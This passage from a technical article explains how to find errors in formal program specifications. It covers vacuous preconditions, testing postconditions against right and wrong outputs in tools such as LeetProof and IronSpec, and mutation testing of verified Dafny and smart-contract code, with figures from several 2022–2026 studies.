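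In a June 2022 white paper, five months after the Notional bug, Certora listed detecting tautological invariants as one of its tools' features and gave the example "if x = 5, then x > 0".

### When only the wrong inputs qualify

One satisfying input shows that a statement isn't completely vacuous, but the statement may still exclude nearly every case the author cares about. Suppose a Dafny method should sort a list s that has no duplicates, and the author writes this precondition:

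```dafny
requires forall i, j ::
  0 <= i < |s| && 0 <= j < |s| ==> s[i] != s[j]
```

The precondition requires the elements at positions i and j to differ, but mistakenly omits the condition that i and j be different positions. When i = j = 0, it requires the first element to differ from itself, so no nonempty list can satisfy it. The empty list satisfies it because there are no positions to compare, so a vacuity check passes. A method that always returns the empty list also meets the specification, even if the postconditions correctly require the output to be in order and a permutation of the input, because the empty list is the only input allowed.

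Certora therefore warns that its vacuity check is not a good measure of coverage. The check is more useful when the author chooses inputs in advance from the cases the theorem or program is supposed to handle, instead of accepting whatever a tool finds. Here, the input [3, 1, 2] would expose the error.

Each such input shows only that the hypotheses hold for that input. If the precondition also limited the list to ten elements, [3, 1, 2] would not reveal the limit. An author can check more inputs by proving that a whole family satisfies the hypotheses, for instance that the list 0, 1, …, n − 1 does for every n. This proof would fail at n = 1 for the faulty precondition and at n = 11 for the length limit. It would still succeed if the precondition wrongly required the input to be sorted already, because every list in the family is sorted.

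## Testing a program specification against right and wrong outputs

Even when a contract's precondition is easy to satisfy, its postcondition may accept wrong results, as "the output is in order" does for sorting. Such errors can be found before anyone writes the program, because a postcondition relates an input to an output and an author can check it on input-output pairs written by hand. For the input [3, 1, 2], a sorting postcondition should accept [1, 2, 3] and reject [1, 2].

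*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (Feng, Kurin and colleagues, 2026) describes LeetProof, a system that automates this. A language model reads a task in English and drafts a Lean specification with about ten test cases, each with an input and its expected output. Lean checks that the draft is well formed, and a language model reviews it for common mistakes. Plausible then tests the draft before LeetProof writes a program and tries to prove it correct.

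### Three checks for each test case

For an input i with expected output o, LeetProof checks that:

- the input meets the precondition: Pre(i)
- the expected output meets the postcondition: Post(i, o)
- no other output does: ¬Post(i, o′) for every o′ ≠ o

A failed precondition check means the specification excludes an input the test's author wanted to cover. The postcondition is too strong if it rejects the expected output, and too weak if it also accepts another output. In each case the test itself could also be wrong.

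One of LeetProof's tasks is to decide whether an array could be the result of sorting some numbers in ascending order and then moving some of them from the front to the back. For example, [3, 4, 1, 2] qualifies, but [1, 3, 2] doesn't. The specification counts "drops", places where the next element is smaller, and treats the first element as the one after the last. An array qualifies if it has at most one drop. [3, 4, 1, 2] drops only from 4 to 1, while [1, 3, 2] drops from 3 to 2 and from the final 2 to the initial 1.

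A draft of the specification had this postcondition:

answer = true → the array has at most one drop.

The test case was [1, 2, 3] with the expected answer true. The input meets the draft's precondition, which requires more than one element, and the postcondition accepts true. But when Plausible looks for another acceptable answer, it finds false. An implication holds whenever its hypothesis fails, so the answer false satisfies this postcondition for any array, and a program that always returns false meets the specification. The solution is to replace "implies" with "if and only if":

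| Array | Answer | With "implies" | With "if and only if" |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 4, 1, 2] | true | accepts | accepts |
| [3, 4, 1, 2] | false | accepts | rejects |
| [1, 3, 2] | true | rejects | rejects |
| [1, 3, 2] | false | accepts | accepts |

On [1, 3, 2], where the correct answer is false, the draft passes all three checks because it rejects true, the only wrong output. A yes-or-no task therefore needs at least one test for each correct answer. The draft's precondition is also wrong because it excludes arrays with fewer than two elements, which the task allows. A test on [1, 2, 3] can't reveal this error, but the draft would fail the precondition check on a one-element array.

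### Where the wrong outputs come from

A Boolean output has only one alternative, but a number or a list has infinitely many. LeetProof first samples outputs at random and then makes small changes to the expected output. It flips Booleans, increases or decreases numbers by a small amount, and changes the sign of integers. In a list, array or string, it changes, deletes or inserts an element. For a pair, it changes one component, or swaps the two if they have the same type. These rules combine, so LeetProof can also change a number inside a list of lists.

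Yueyang Feng, one of LeetProof's developers, explains in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications* (2026) that testing a specification only on random outputs works badly, because the wrong outputs it accepts tend to look much like the right one. Feng gives an example from CLEVER, a collection of programming tasks with Lean specifications. The task is to write a number in binary and put "db" at both ends, so that 32 becomes "db100000db". The specification converts each character between the two ends to a digit by subtracting 48, the character code of "0". The code of "/" is 47, and because the subtraction never goes below zero, "/" also counts as the digit 0. The specification therefore accepts "db/db" as well as "db0db" for the input 0.

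A random string of five ASCII characters starts and ends with "db" about once in 268 million attempts. A single small change to the middle character of "db0db" produces another such string. The specification also never requires the digits to be 0 or 1, a gap Feng doesn't mention, so it accepts "db5db" for the input 5.

VERINA, a similar collection, has a task that asks for the last position of a number in a sorted array, or −1 if the number is absent. Its specification made two demands:

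- If the result is at least 0, the array holds the number at that position and nowhere after it.
- If the result is −1, the array doesn't contain the number.

Neither of the specification's requirements applies to a result of −2, so a program that returns −2 for every input meets the specification. LeetProof can find this error by subtracting 1 from an expected output of −1. Adding 1 instead gives 0, which the specification wrongly accepts when the array is empty and the number is 0, because Lean returns a default value, here 0, when a program looks up a position that doesn't exist. Requiring the result to be at least −1 and less than the array's length fixes both errors.

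Feng and colleagues don't include swapping two elements among the changes they list for arrays and lists. Suppose a sorting specification requires the output to be a permutation of the input but doesn't require it to be in order. Changing, deleting or inserting one element of [1, 2, 3] never gives a permutation of it, so only the random samples could expose the error. They are more likely to if the expected output is very short, such as [0, 1]. An author can also supply a wrong output like [2, 1, 3] by hand.

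A postcondition that contains "there exists" needs a limit on the search, like the bounds added to the earlier claim about primes. For example, if the result must appear at some position i in the array, LeetProof looks in the formula for a limit on i, such as the array's length. It has Lean prove that the limit is valid, then tries every i below it. This bounded enumeration lets LeetProof evaluate the postcondition on wrong outputs, but it doesn't generate those outputs.

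### Tasks with several correct outputs

The requirement that no other output be acceptable makes sense only if each input has one correct output. Suppose the task is to return any position of the number 7 in an array. For [7, 7], the expected output might be 0. Adding 1 to that output gives 1, which is also correct, so a correct specification accepts it and fails the check. Feng mentions quicksort's partitioning step, which puts small elements before large ones but may leave each group in any order.

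An author can remove the false alarm by requiring the first position of 7, but this makes the specification too strong. When Feng and colleagues evaluated LeetProof, two of its specifications had restrictions like this, such as a tie-breaking rule that wasn't part of the task. They attribute this to a preference for specifications that allow only one output.

Feng suggests a more permissive check, in which any two accepted outputs must be equivalent under a definition the user provides. For partitioning, two outputs could count as equivalent if they have the same elements before the dividing point and the same elements after it. The user then has to get this definition right too.

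### Errors in generated and human-written specifications

VERINA has 189 tasks, each with a human-written reference specification. Feng and colleagues left out one whose data structure prevented an automatic comparison, and had LeetProof write specifications for the other 188. They then used the AI prover Aristotle to try to prove each one equivalent to the reference. This requires the preconditions to agree, and the postconditions to agree on every input that meets the precondition. Where they couldn't establish equivalence, they compared the two specifications by hand:

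| Result | Specifications |
|---|---|
| Equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Different because the reference is faulty | 16 |
| Slightly different precondition, but valid | 14 |
| Different reading of an ambiguous task | 3 |
| Adds a restriction that the task doesn't state | 2 |
| Incorrect | 3 |

Feng and colleagues report an accuracy of 97.4%, but some of their counts conflict. They count the results in the first four rows as correct or defensible and give the total as 169, but these rows add up to 183. Leaving out the 14 specifications with a slightly different precondition gives 169. They describe only the last row as genuine errors, but give the number of errors as five, which is the total of the last two rows. The accuracy figure is based on five errors, since 183 of 188 is 97.3%. About 80% of the specifications were equivalent to the reference, and the rest of the accuracy figure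 depends on the developers' own judgement.

Seven faulty specifications had passed the language model's review, and testing caught two. The other five are all too restrictive. One, for example, applies an input limit to the output. A test can expose such an error only if its input or expected output violates the extra condition, and none of the generated tests did. The same model wrote the tests and the specification, which probably makes missing these errors more likely. Trying more wrong outputs wouldn't help, because a specification that is too restrictive rejects those as well.

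Feng and colleagues also ran the checks on the reference specifications in VERINA and CLEVER, using the benchmarks' own test cases. Within a day, on one laptop and without a language model, they found 13 problems in VERINA and 18 in CLEVER. They found three more in VERINA by comparing LeetProof's specifications with the references, for a total of 16. The flawed specifications make up 8.5% of VERINA's 189 and 11.2% of CLEVER's 161, and Feng and colleagues put the overall rate at roughly 10%.

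This understates the rate for CLEVER. Feng explains that CLEVER doesn't separate preconditions from postconditions, and that a script could convert only 104 of its specifications into the form the checks need. The 18 problems therefore amount to 17% of the number of specifications tested. Sixteen are specifications that are too weak, and one is only possibly incorrect. The last is a bug in a reference program for running maxima, which starts from 0 and so returns [0] for the list [−3]. VERINA's developers have addressed 15 of their 16 problems. CLEVER's developers acknowledged all 18 but had not released fixes by May 2026.

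### Proving a test instead of sampling

In 2024 Shuvendu Lahiri proposed symbolic specification testing, in which a verifier such as Dafny has to prove from the specification alone that a concrete test passes. For sorting, it might have to prove that the result for [3, 1, 2] is [1, 2, 3]. If the postcondition requires only that the result be in order and contain every element of the input, the proof fails, because [1, 2, 3, 10] also qualifies. A successful proof rules out all other outputs at once, whereas sampling can try only some of them.

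Feng describes such a proof as essentially combining LeetProof's three checks, but it doesn't establish that the postcondition accepts the expected output. The earlier contract requires the output to be both in order and equal to the input. No output satisfies this for [3, 1, 2], so the verifier can prove anything about the result, including that it equals [1, 2, 3]. The test then passes even though no program can meet the specification. Whoever writes the specification therefore has to check separately that the postcondition accepts [1, 2, 3].

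IronSpec's spec-testing proofs let the author test right and wrong outputs separately. Each is a small Dafny lemma about particular values. The lemma below tests whether a sorting specification rejects an output that has lost an element:

```dafny
lemma RejectsMissingElement(input: seq<int>, output: seq<int>)
  requires input == [42, 1, 500]
  requires output == [42, 500]
  ensures !SortSpec(input, output)
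{ }
```

If `SortSpec` requires only that the output be in order, Dafny can't prove the lemma. That failure alone doesn't show that the lemma is false, because Dafny sometimes needs extra proof steps to prove a true lemma. Goldweber and colleagues recommend negating the conclusion before adding such steps. Here that means removing the exclamation mark, which stands for "not". Dafny can prove the resulting lemma, so the specification accepts the faulty output.

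Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 of these lemmas for five small specifications in which they had planted errors. Dafny proved 49 without help, and the other 21 needed an average of 1.7 extra lines. The lemmas exposed every planted error, but the same people had planted the errors and written the lemmas. Detecting all ten faulty sorting specifications took both lemmas about right outputs and lemmas about wrong outputs.

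They also used the method on QBFT, a protocol that lets computers agree on the next block of a blockchain even if some of them misbehave. Its specification includes a model of what a misbehaving computer can do. Such a computer should be able to copy any signature it has received, but Dafny proved the negation of a lemma stating this, because the model allowed copying from only some types of message. Another lemma showed that a misbehaving computer could use honest computers' signatures without having received them, which should be impossible. The specification of a function that creates new blocks was also too weak.

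QBFT's proof of safety succeeded despite these errors because they partly cancelled each other out. When Goldweber and colleagues allowed misbehaving computers to copy signatures freely, the proof failed, and they constructed a concrete case that violated the protocol's safety property.

Feng and colleagues tried proof-based tests in LeetProof but found them too resource-intensive. Dafny turns most tests into problems about arithmetic, arrays and lists that its solver can settle in milliseconds. Lean's logic is richer, and automatic solvers can handle a smaller share of its proofs. Many tests in Lean require induction or reasoning about recursive functions, so a person or an AI prover has to write the proof. According to Feng, the resources needed for dozens of tests in Dafny are enough for only three or four in Lean. The team also tried AI-written proofs for all of LeetProof's checks, and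 found that even simple tasks took far more time and computation than testing did.

Testing was much faster on VERINA too. The tests that found 13 faulty references took nine minutes, whereas comparing specifications with Aristotle took about eight hours. However, proving two specifications equivalent for all inputs is harder than proving a single test.

Proofs can be difficult in Dafny as well. Feng and colleagues note that ATLAS, a system that generates verified Dafny programs, tried to prove that no alternative output satisfies a specification, which was often too hard for the solver. Feng argues that an author loses little by testing instead, because neither method offers certainty and a proof-based test is only as good as the case it covers. For that case, though, a proof would catch the missing order requirement that LeetProof's list mutations can't reveal.

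### Inputs and outputs that the contract never mentions

IronSpec's sanity checker needs neither test cases nor proofs. It reads a Dafny method's contract and checks which inputs and outputs the postconditions mention:

| What the checker finds | Severity |
|---|---|
| The postconditions depend on only part of the input | low |
| The postconditions constrain only part of the output | medium |
| No postcondition depends on the input | high |
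| No postcondition constrains the output | high |

The sorting specification that only requires the output to be in order gets a high-severity warning because it doesn't refer to the input. A less severe warning may be harmless, since some methods don't need to constrain every part of their output.

Goldweber and colleagues ran the checker on six verified open-source systems, and its warnings led them to five errors. A high-severity warning led to one in TrueSAT, a SAT solver, where the contract for constructing a formula ignored the input. Medium-severity warnings led to the other four: another in TrueSAT, one in a specification of the Ethereum blockchain, and two in an encryption library from Amazon Web Services. Each of these four took less than an hour to confirm, and in each the contract covered only some of the output's many fields.

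The Amazon library's contracts for encryption and decryption allowed a method to return a single zero byte for any input. The actual programs appeared correct in all five cases. Goldweber and colleagues confirmed the specification errors by writing faulty programs that Dafny still verified.

A contract can mention every variable and still be too weak, as with the earlier Lean specification for sorting a list and removing its duplicates. A checker like this one would not flag such a contract.

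### Scoring specifications on wrong outputs

Researchers also use wrong outputs to measure how well language models write specifications. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, asked six models for Rocq specifications of 164 Python tasks. They made ten wrong outputs per task by changing operators in the task's reference program, running the altered program, and keeping results that differed from the correct ones. The correct outputs came from an existing test collection with an average of 756 per task.

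A specification passes only if a language model proves in Rocq that the specification accepts every correct output and fails to prove that it accepts any wrong one. For each wrong output, the model first predicts whether the specification accepts it, and attempts a proof only if the prediction is yes. A specification that is too weak can therefore pass because the model predicted wrongly or couldn't find the proof.

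The scores ranged from 1.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but some of the specifications that failed may have been correct. When Yang and colleagues tested the human-written specifications, the best model could prove that they accept every correct output in only 30% of the tasks, so much of the difficulty lies in the proofs. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) handles wrong outputs more strictly. It evaluates contracts that language models wrote for Rust functions, together with programs and proofs. A contract gets credit for a wrong output only if Verus proves that the precondition allows the input and the postcondition rejects the output. Without the requirement on the input, a contract could score well by excluding valid inputs.

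The two studies also differ in how they decide which outputs are wrong. Yang and colleagues treat an output as wrong if it differs from the reference program's, which can penalize a correct specification when a task has several correct answers. Wang and colleagues generate candidate wrong outputs with a language model and simple mutation rules, and keep only those that the reference contract rejects. This avoids penalizing correct specifications if the reference contract is right.

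The test collection has 4,716 correct outputs, 4,028 wrong outputs and 2,897 invalid inputs for 762 tasks. Verus had already accepted 7,081 of the programs with their contracts. Of these contracts, 23.6% failed at least one test. Among the 4,749 that passed every test, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to the reference contract. The rest may still be correct, since Verus may have failed to find a proof.

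To find out which errors the tests can detect, Wang and colleagues took contracts that were equivalent to their references and changed each one in a known direction. They kept a change only if Verus still accepted the program:

| Change | Altered contracts | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter precondition | 394 | 391 |
| Looser precondition | 62 | 46 |
| Looser postcondition | 415 | 334 |
| Stricter postcondition | 72 | 0 |

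All 334 detections of a looser postcondition came from wrong outputs. When the tests missed a looser condition, it was usually because none of them depended on the missing part. In one task, Wang and colleagues removed the requirement N > 0 from the precondition, but every invalid input in the tests also broke the requirement that the array have length N, so the altered contract still rejected them all.

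A good wrong output violates only one requirement. For the input [3, 1, 2], the output [2, 1, 3] tests whether a sorting contract requires order, and [1, 2] tests whether it requires a permutation. The output [3, 1] violates both requirements, so a contract that omits either one will still reject it.

The tests detected none of the stricter postconditions because the correct outputs came from running the reference program. For example, if a task allows any position where 7 appears but the program always returns the first, a contract that demands the first position accepts every correct output in the tests. Only a correct output that the program never produces, such as a later position, could expose the error. LeetProof's tests may have missed the added tie-breaking rules for a similar reason, if the expected outputs happened to follow the same rules.

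These tests also depend on the reference contract. One reference contract, for finding the minimum of an array, did not require the result to be an element of the array. A contract with this gap can accept 0 as the minimum of [3, 5], so the tests can't use 0 as a wrong output. Wang and colleagues noticed the problem because all 11 accepted contracts for this task, from five models, included the missing requirement. After they added it, Verus proved 10 of the 11 equivalent to the reference. They found 36 probable defects of various kinds among 61 reference contracts they had selected as suspicious.

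## Mutating the program to see whether the specification notices

Testing a contract with wrong outputs checks it on one input at a time. If a verified program already exists, its author can instead test the contract with whole wrong programs, which the verifier checks on every input at once. The author makes one small change to the program, producing a mutant, and verifies it against the same contract. A mutant is killed if the verifier rejects it. If it still verifies, it has survived, which suggests that the contract is too weak.

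Mutation testing dates from the 1970s, when programmers began using it to evaluate test suites. A suite that passes on a program with a planted fault needs more tests. Here the contract takes the place of the test suite.

### Mutation operators and the mutation score

A mutation operator is a rule for changing code. The tool MutDafny, which Amaral and colleagues built for Dafny, has 40 of them, including these:

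| Operator | Original | Mutant |
|---|---|---|
| Replace an arithmetic operator | `x + y` | `x - y` |
| Replace a comparison | `i < n` | `i <= n` |
| Replace an expression with a fixed value | `total` | `0` |
| Delete a statement | `count := count + 1;` | (nothing) |
| Leave a loop at once | (start of the loop body) | `break;` |
| Read a different field | `item.price * item.stock` | `item.price * item.price` |
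| Swap two arguments | `Pay(sender, receiver)` | `Pay(receiver, sender)` |

MutDafny makes a separate mutant for each place where a mutation operator applies. It avoids some changes that would fail for uninteresting reasons. For example, it swaps +, − and × with one another but never replaces them with division, because Dafny rejects a division unless it can prove that the divisor isn't zero.

Besides killed and surviving mutants, there are invalid ones, which Dafny rejects before it starts verifying, and ones that time out, by default after 20 seconds. The mutation score leaves out both of these:

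mutation score = killed / (killed + surviving).

Suppose a program has 100 mutants, of which 70 are killed, 20 survive, 6 are invalid and 4 time out. Its score is 70/90, or 78%.

### An intersection that is always empty

The array-intersection program mentioned earlier shows what a survivor looks like. This version uses lists instead of arrays:

```dafny
method Shared(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (res: seq<int>)
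  ensures forall x :: x in res ==> x in a && x in b
  ensures forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |res| ==> res[j] != res[k]
{
  res := [];
  for i := 0 to |a|
    invariant forall x :: x in res ==> x in a && x in b
    invariant forall j, k :: 0 <= j < k < |res| ==> res[j] != res[k]
  {
    if a[i] in b && a[i] !in res {
      res := res + [a[i]];
    }
  }
}
```

The method goes through a and collects each element that is also in b and isn't yet in the result. The postconditions require every element of the result to be in both lists and no element to appear twice. The two `invariant` lines state conditions that hold before and after each pass through the loop. Dafny needs them because it proves the postconditions without running the loop. It checks that each pass preserves the invariants, then uses them in the proof.

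For a = [5, 2, 2, 1] and b = [2, 5, 8], the method returns [5, 2]. Five mutants behave as follows:

| Change | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Replace "and" with "or" in the condition | [5, 2, 2, 1] | killed |
| Drop the check that the element is new | [5, 2, 2] | killed |
| Delete the `if` block | [] | survives |
| Leave the loop at once | [] | survives |
| Start the loop at 1 instead of 0 | [2] | killed |

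Both survivors return the empty list for every input, which the first postcondition accepts. Replacing its implication with an equivalence repairs it:

```dafny
  ensures forall x :: x in res <==> x in a && x in b
```

With this change alone, Dafny would also reject the correct program, because the invariants don't record that the loop has collected everything so far. The author therefore has to add one that does:

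```dafny
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i && a[j] in b ==> a[j] in res
```

The original program now verifies again, and both survivors fail.

The last mutant in the table also returns a list that the weak contract accepts, yet Dafny rejects the mutant. When a is empty, the loop would have to count up from 1 to 0, which Dafny doesn't allow, so the kill gives no information about the contract.

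The weakness in this contract is easy to overlook. *MBPP-DFY*, the collection the program comes from, labels a contract for this task as strong. Lahiri scored that contract only 0.6 out of 1 in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (2024), after changing outputs instead of the program.

### MutDafny on 794 programs

Amaral and colleagues ran MutDafny on 794 verified programs totaling 43,178 lines. Most came from DafnyBench, a collection gathered largely from GitHub, and 51 came from Amazon's encryption library and a Dafny model of the machine that runs Ethereum contracts.

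| Outcome | Mutants | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Killed | 76,517 | 64.6% |
| Survived | 30,459 | 25.7% |
| Invalid | 10,996 | 9.3% |
| Timed out | 486 | 0.4% |
| Total | 118,458 | 100% |

The programs scored 82% on average. The score for all the mutants pooled together was lower, at 71.5%, so programs with many mutants tended to score worse. Testing a file took 22 minutes on average, though half the files took between 2 and 13 minutes.

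Of the survivors, 19,424 were in code that had no postconditions of its own. Such a mutant can still be killed if the change breaks the contract of a method that calls the code, but its survival is unsurprising. The other 11,035 were in methods with postconditions. One person read 284 of these, from 24 randomly chosen files, in eight hours. At that rate, reading all 11,035 would take about 310 hours.

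Of the 284 survivors, 77 pointed to weak contracts, 157 behaved exactly like the original program, and Amaral and colleagues couldn't decide about the other 50. The 77 came from only five contracts:

- A method inserts a value into a binary search tree. Its contract requires the result to be a valid search tree but not to contain the value.
- A method adds up the common divisors of two numbers. Its contract requires only that the sum be no smaller than any of them, so for 4 and 6, whose common divisors are 1 and 2, it accepts 2 as well as 3.
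- A method returns the elements of one array that are missing from another. Its contract accepts the empty list.
- Two methods return the elements that two arrays share. Their contracts accept the empty list too.

All five contracts allow a program to omit something it should include. Replacing an expression with a fixed value exposed all five, although this operator produced only 12% of all mutants. Deleting a statement exposed two. For the array-intersection program, the breakdown by operator lists two revealing mutants, one that uses a fixed value and one that exits the loop immediately. It does not list the deleted `if` block that the paper uses to introduce the problem.

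Only one of the five findings was clearly new. Language models had written four of the programs for an earlier study. Its researchers had already reported one of the weaknesses, and they told Amaral and colleagues that others had found two more. Nobody could confirm the search tree finding with the developers because the repository was no longer available.

### Survivors that reveal no mistake

More than half of the survivors that Amaral and colleagues read were equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original. Consider a method that returns the smaller of x and y:

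```dafny
if x <= y { m := x; } else { m := y; }
```

Changing `<=` to `<` changes which branch runs only when x and y are equal, and then both branches return the same number, so no correct contract can reject this mutant. Because no algorithm can recognize every equivalent mutant, some will always need a person or a proof to identify them.

Equivalent mutants make the score too low. If 11 of the 20 survivors in the earlier example are equivalent, roughly the share that Amaral and colleagues found, excluding them raises the score to 70/79, or 89%. A score below 100% is no evidence of a weak contract until someone has checked whether the survivors are equivalent.

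A mutant can also differ from the original in a way the author doesn't mind. Suppose a variant of `Shared` adds each new element at the front of the result, so it returns [2, 5] instead of [5, 2]. Even the repaired contract accepts this variant. If the order doesn't matter, the contract should leave it unspecified.

Ji (2023), in *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems*, uses a program's test suite to separate mistakes from intended freedom. The tests and the specification come from the same requirements, but different people usually write them, so they are less likely to share an omission. Ji's tool, Fast, runs each mutant through both:

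| Verifier | Tests | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| accepts | fail | the specification omits something that the tests check |
| accepts | pass | an equivalent mutant, an intended freedom, or a gap in both |
| rejects | pass | a gap in the tests, or proof annotations that no longer fit the code |
| rejects | fail | no sign of a problem |

Ji treats the first row as confirming a gap, with no manual check needed. That goes a little too far, because a test can be stricter than its author intended. A test that expects exactly [5, 2] from `Shared` would fail on [2, 5], and Fast would report a gap even if the order doesn't matter.

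Fast found gaps in the specifications of two verified codebases. In the Diem payment system, about 2,000 lines of smart-contract code in a language developed at Meta, it made 16 findings. The developers fixed 13 and judged three harmless. In s2n-tls, Amazon's implementation of the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Ji counts 21 blind spots. Formal-methods specialists wrote the specifications for both projects, so these results are better evidence than student exercises that experts leave such gaps.

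### Kills for the wrong reason

A killed mutant is weaker evidence than it seems, because the verifier may reject it for a reason unrelated to the contract. Loop invariants are a common cause. Here is a method that should return n but has a contract that is too weak:

```dafny
method CountTo(n: nat) returns (i: nat)
  ensures i >= n
{
  i := 0;
  while i < n
    invariant i <= n
  {
    i := i + 1;
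  }
}
```

A mutant that adds 2 instead of 1 returns n + 1 whenever n is odd. The contract accepts n + 1, so this mutant ought to survive and expose the weakness. But when i is n − 1, adding 2 takes it past n and breaks the invariant, so Dafny rejects the mutant. This raises the score and leaves the weakness undetected.

Whether this counts as a false kill depends on what belongs to the specification. The Diem developers told Ji that they treat loop invariants as part of it, since rewriting the loop as a recursive function would turn its invariants into a precondition and a postcondition. Ji leaves the question open. But the invariant doesn't help someone who calls `CountTo`, because Dafny lets the caller rely only on the contract, which guarantees that i is at least n.

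*DSpec2Test* (Pinto, Faria and colleagues, 2026) provides some data on how often this happens. It describes a tool that generates tests from a Dafny contract alone. To evaluate the tool, the researchers took 170 MutDafny mutants, from 17 programs, that had failed verification. On inspection, 22 didn't compile. Of the other 148, 17 (11%) behaved the same as the original program, so Dafny presumably rejected them because the mutation had broken an annotation.

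The generated tests caught 123 of the remaining 131 mutants, 106 because a test failed and 17 because the mutant ran forever. So for most of these kills, the fault was in the mutant's behaviour and not just in its annotations. Running such tests on killed mutants is an easy way to tell the two cases apart. But the sample was small and left out programs that use arrays or class fields.

Sometimes the verifier can't find a proof, as with the Dafny lemmas described earlier, so the true result is unknown. In *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, Lahiri argues that a failure is still strong evidence when two proof attempts differ only in one output value, because the reasoning should be nearly identical. The argument is weaker for a mutated program, because the mutation can affect the whole proof. The mutation score excludes timeouts because their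 result is also unknown, but it counts a quick failure as a kill.

A program that copies its specification can also earn a high score. In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (2026), one language-model agent writes a Dafny specification of eligibility rules and another writes a method that should meet it. The researchers don't treat successful verification as proof that the agents agree, so they check whether the specification distinguishes mutants with altered eligibility conditions. They separately look for methods that call the specification's predicate, `MatchSpec`. A method that only returns the value of `MatchSpec` satisfies the contract automatically, and almost any change to the method would violate the contract, so all its mutants might be killed even if `MatchSpec` is wrong.

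### Which properties catch which faults

A specification often consists of several properties, and planted faults can show what each contributes. John Hughes, who created QuickCheck with Koen Claessen, wrote eight faulty versions of a library for binary search trees that store values under keys. In one, inserting a key discards the rest of the tree. In another, inserting a key that is already present leaves the tree unchanged instead of updating the value. Others delete too much, or combine two trees in the wrong order. Hughes then tested each version against properties of several kinds:

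| Kind of property | What it checks | Faults caught | Average tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | the result is a properly ordered tree | 3 of 8 | not reported |
| Postcondition | the result fits the arguments, e.g. a search finds an inserted key | 8 of 8 | 77 |
| Metamorphic | two related calls give related results, e.g. inserting two different keys in either order | 8 of 8 | 56 |
| Model-based | the operation matches a simpler one on a sorted list of keys and values | 8 of 8 | 5.8 |

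The averages cover seven faults. Hughes left out the eighth, which made insertion create duplicate keys, because it corrupted the test data. The test generator built its random trees by insertion, so the fault made properties of correct operations fail.

The weak search-tree contract that MutDafny exposed is mainly a validity property. Validity properties missed five of Hughes's eight faults, since a tree that has lost most of its contents can still be correctly ordered. The model-based properties did well because each describes the entire result of an operation, which makes them a complete specification. But someone has to write the model, and if it resembles the program too closely, it may contain the same mistakes.

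Hughes describes a fault in the operation that combines two trees. Finding it took 50 tests on average with the postcondition and 8.4 with the model-based property, although the two are logically equivalent. The postcondition checks one random key per test, whereas the model-based property compares all of them. A proof covers every key with either property, so this difference matters less for a verifier.

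Certora's *Gambit* describes a tool that shows this kind of information for smart contracts. Phipathananunth (2022) introduced it in *Using Mutations to Analyze Formal Specifications* as a prototype for "mutation verification". Gambit makes mutants of a contract written in Solidity, the main language for Ethereum, and Certora's verifier checks each one against the contract's rules. A diagram shows which rules caught which mutants, and a list of uncaught mutants suggests where to strengthen the specification.

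The diagram also comes with the share of rules that caught at least one mutant. A rule that can't fail catches nothing, so this figure could have drawn attention to a tautology like the one in Notional's specification. Another figure, "Solo Rules", is the share of caught mutants that only one rule caught. If the rules catch 50 mutants and 20 of these are caught by only one rule, the figure is 40%. Certora considers a higher value better because it means less overlap between rules. But overlap doesn't make a specification accept incorrect programs, so a low value doesn't suggest that the specification is wrong. In its account, Certora doesn't say how many flaws Gambit has revealed.

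Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, applied mutation to model checking, in which a tool explores the reachable states of a system and checks formulas about all its possible runs. They mutated two models:

| Model | Formulas | Best single formula | All formulas together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller for a pump in a mine | 12 | 34% | 61% |
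| Software framework for an experiment at CERN | 17 | 36% | 40% |

The pump's formulas complement one another, since together they killed far more mutants than any one did alone. The CERN formulas mostly killed the same mutants, which leaves much of the model's behaviour unconstrained.

Two of the pump formulas killed no mutants. Both concern the main hazard, a pump that keeps running when there is methane in the mine. Cordy and colleagues suggest that such formulas are either trivial or so intricate that only a very different model would violate them. In the second case, deleting a formula because it killed no mutants would remove a safety requirement.

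The scores need some caution. The paper gives totals of 88 and 406 mutants, but its percentages fit totals of 96 and 407. One of the CERN formulas, as printed, means that if a thread has stopped, then it has stopped. Nothing can violate this, yet the paper reports that it killed 22% of the mutants. Either a symbol is missing from the formula or those mutants failed for some other reason.

Model checking also has a wider version of the equivalent-mutant problem. The formulas must hold for every run of the system, so if every run of a mutant is also a possible run of the original, any formula true of the original is true of the mutant. For example, suppose a pump controller can either start the pump or wait, and a mutant always waits. If the original could also wait forever, no such formula that holds for the original can rule out the mutant. Cordy and colleagues call such mutants "subsumed".

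### Whether small changes stand in for real mistakes

A mutant can be useful without resembling a human error. If a clearly wrong program still verifies, the contract is too weak. Realism matters for the mutation score, because killing 90% of mutants doesn't necessarily mean catching 90% of the mistakes people make. It also matters for weaknesses in the contract that no small change to the program can expose.

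The earlier sorting contract compares sets instead of multisets, so it accepts [1, 2] for the input [2, 1, 1]. A program that exploits this has to remove repeated elements while keeping one copy of each. A small change to an ordinary sorting program is more likely to lose some elements altogether, which the contract rejects when the input has no repeats. The contract could therefore kill every mutant that isn't equivalent and still be wrong. Someone who misread the task as "sort and remove duplicates" would write a program that exposes the error.

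Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, raise two objections to fixed operators. Their mutants differ from the original in only one or two places, and they miss subtle bugs that people introduce by writing the code another way, for instance with a different kind of loop. Endres and colleagues instead have a language model write many programs for the same task and keep the wrong ones as mutants. A program counts as wrong if its output differs from the reference program's on at least one test input. The score of a postcondition is then

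(mutants whose output violates it on at least one test input) / (all mutants).

This removes equivalent mutants, since every mutant has a known wrong output. The mutants must also differ from one another on some test, so copies of the same mistake can't dominate the score. However, like the tests of Yang and colleagues, the method counts a valid alternative answer as wrong.

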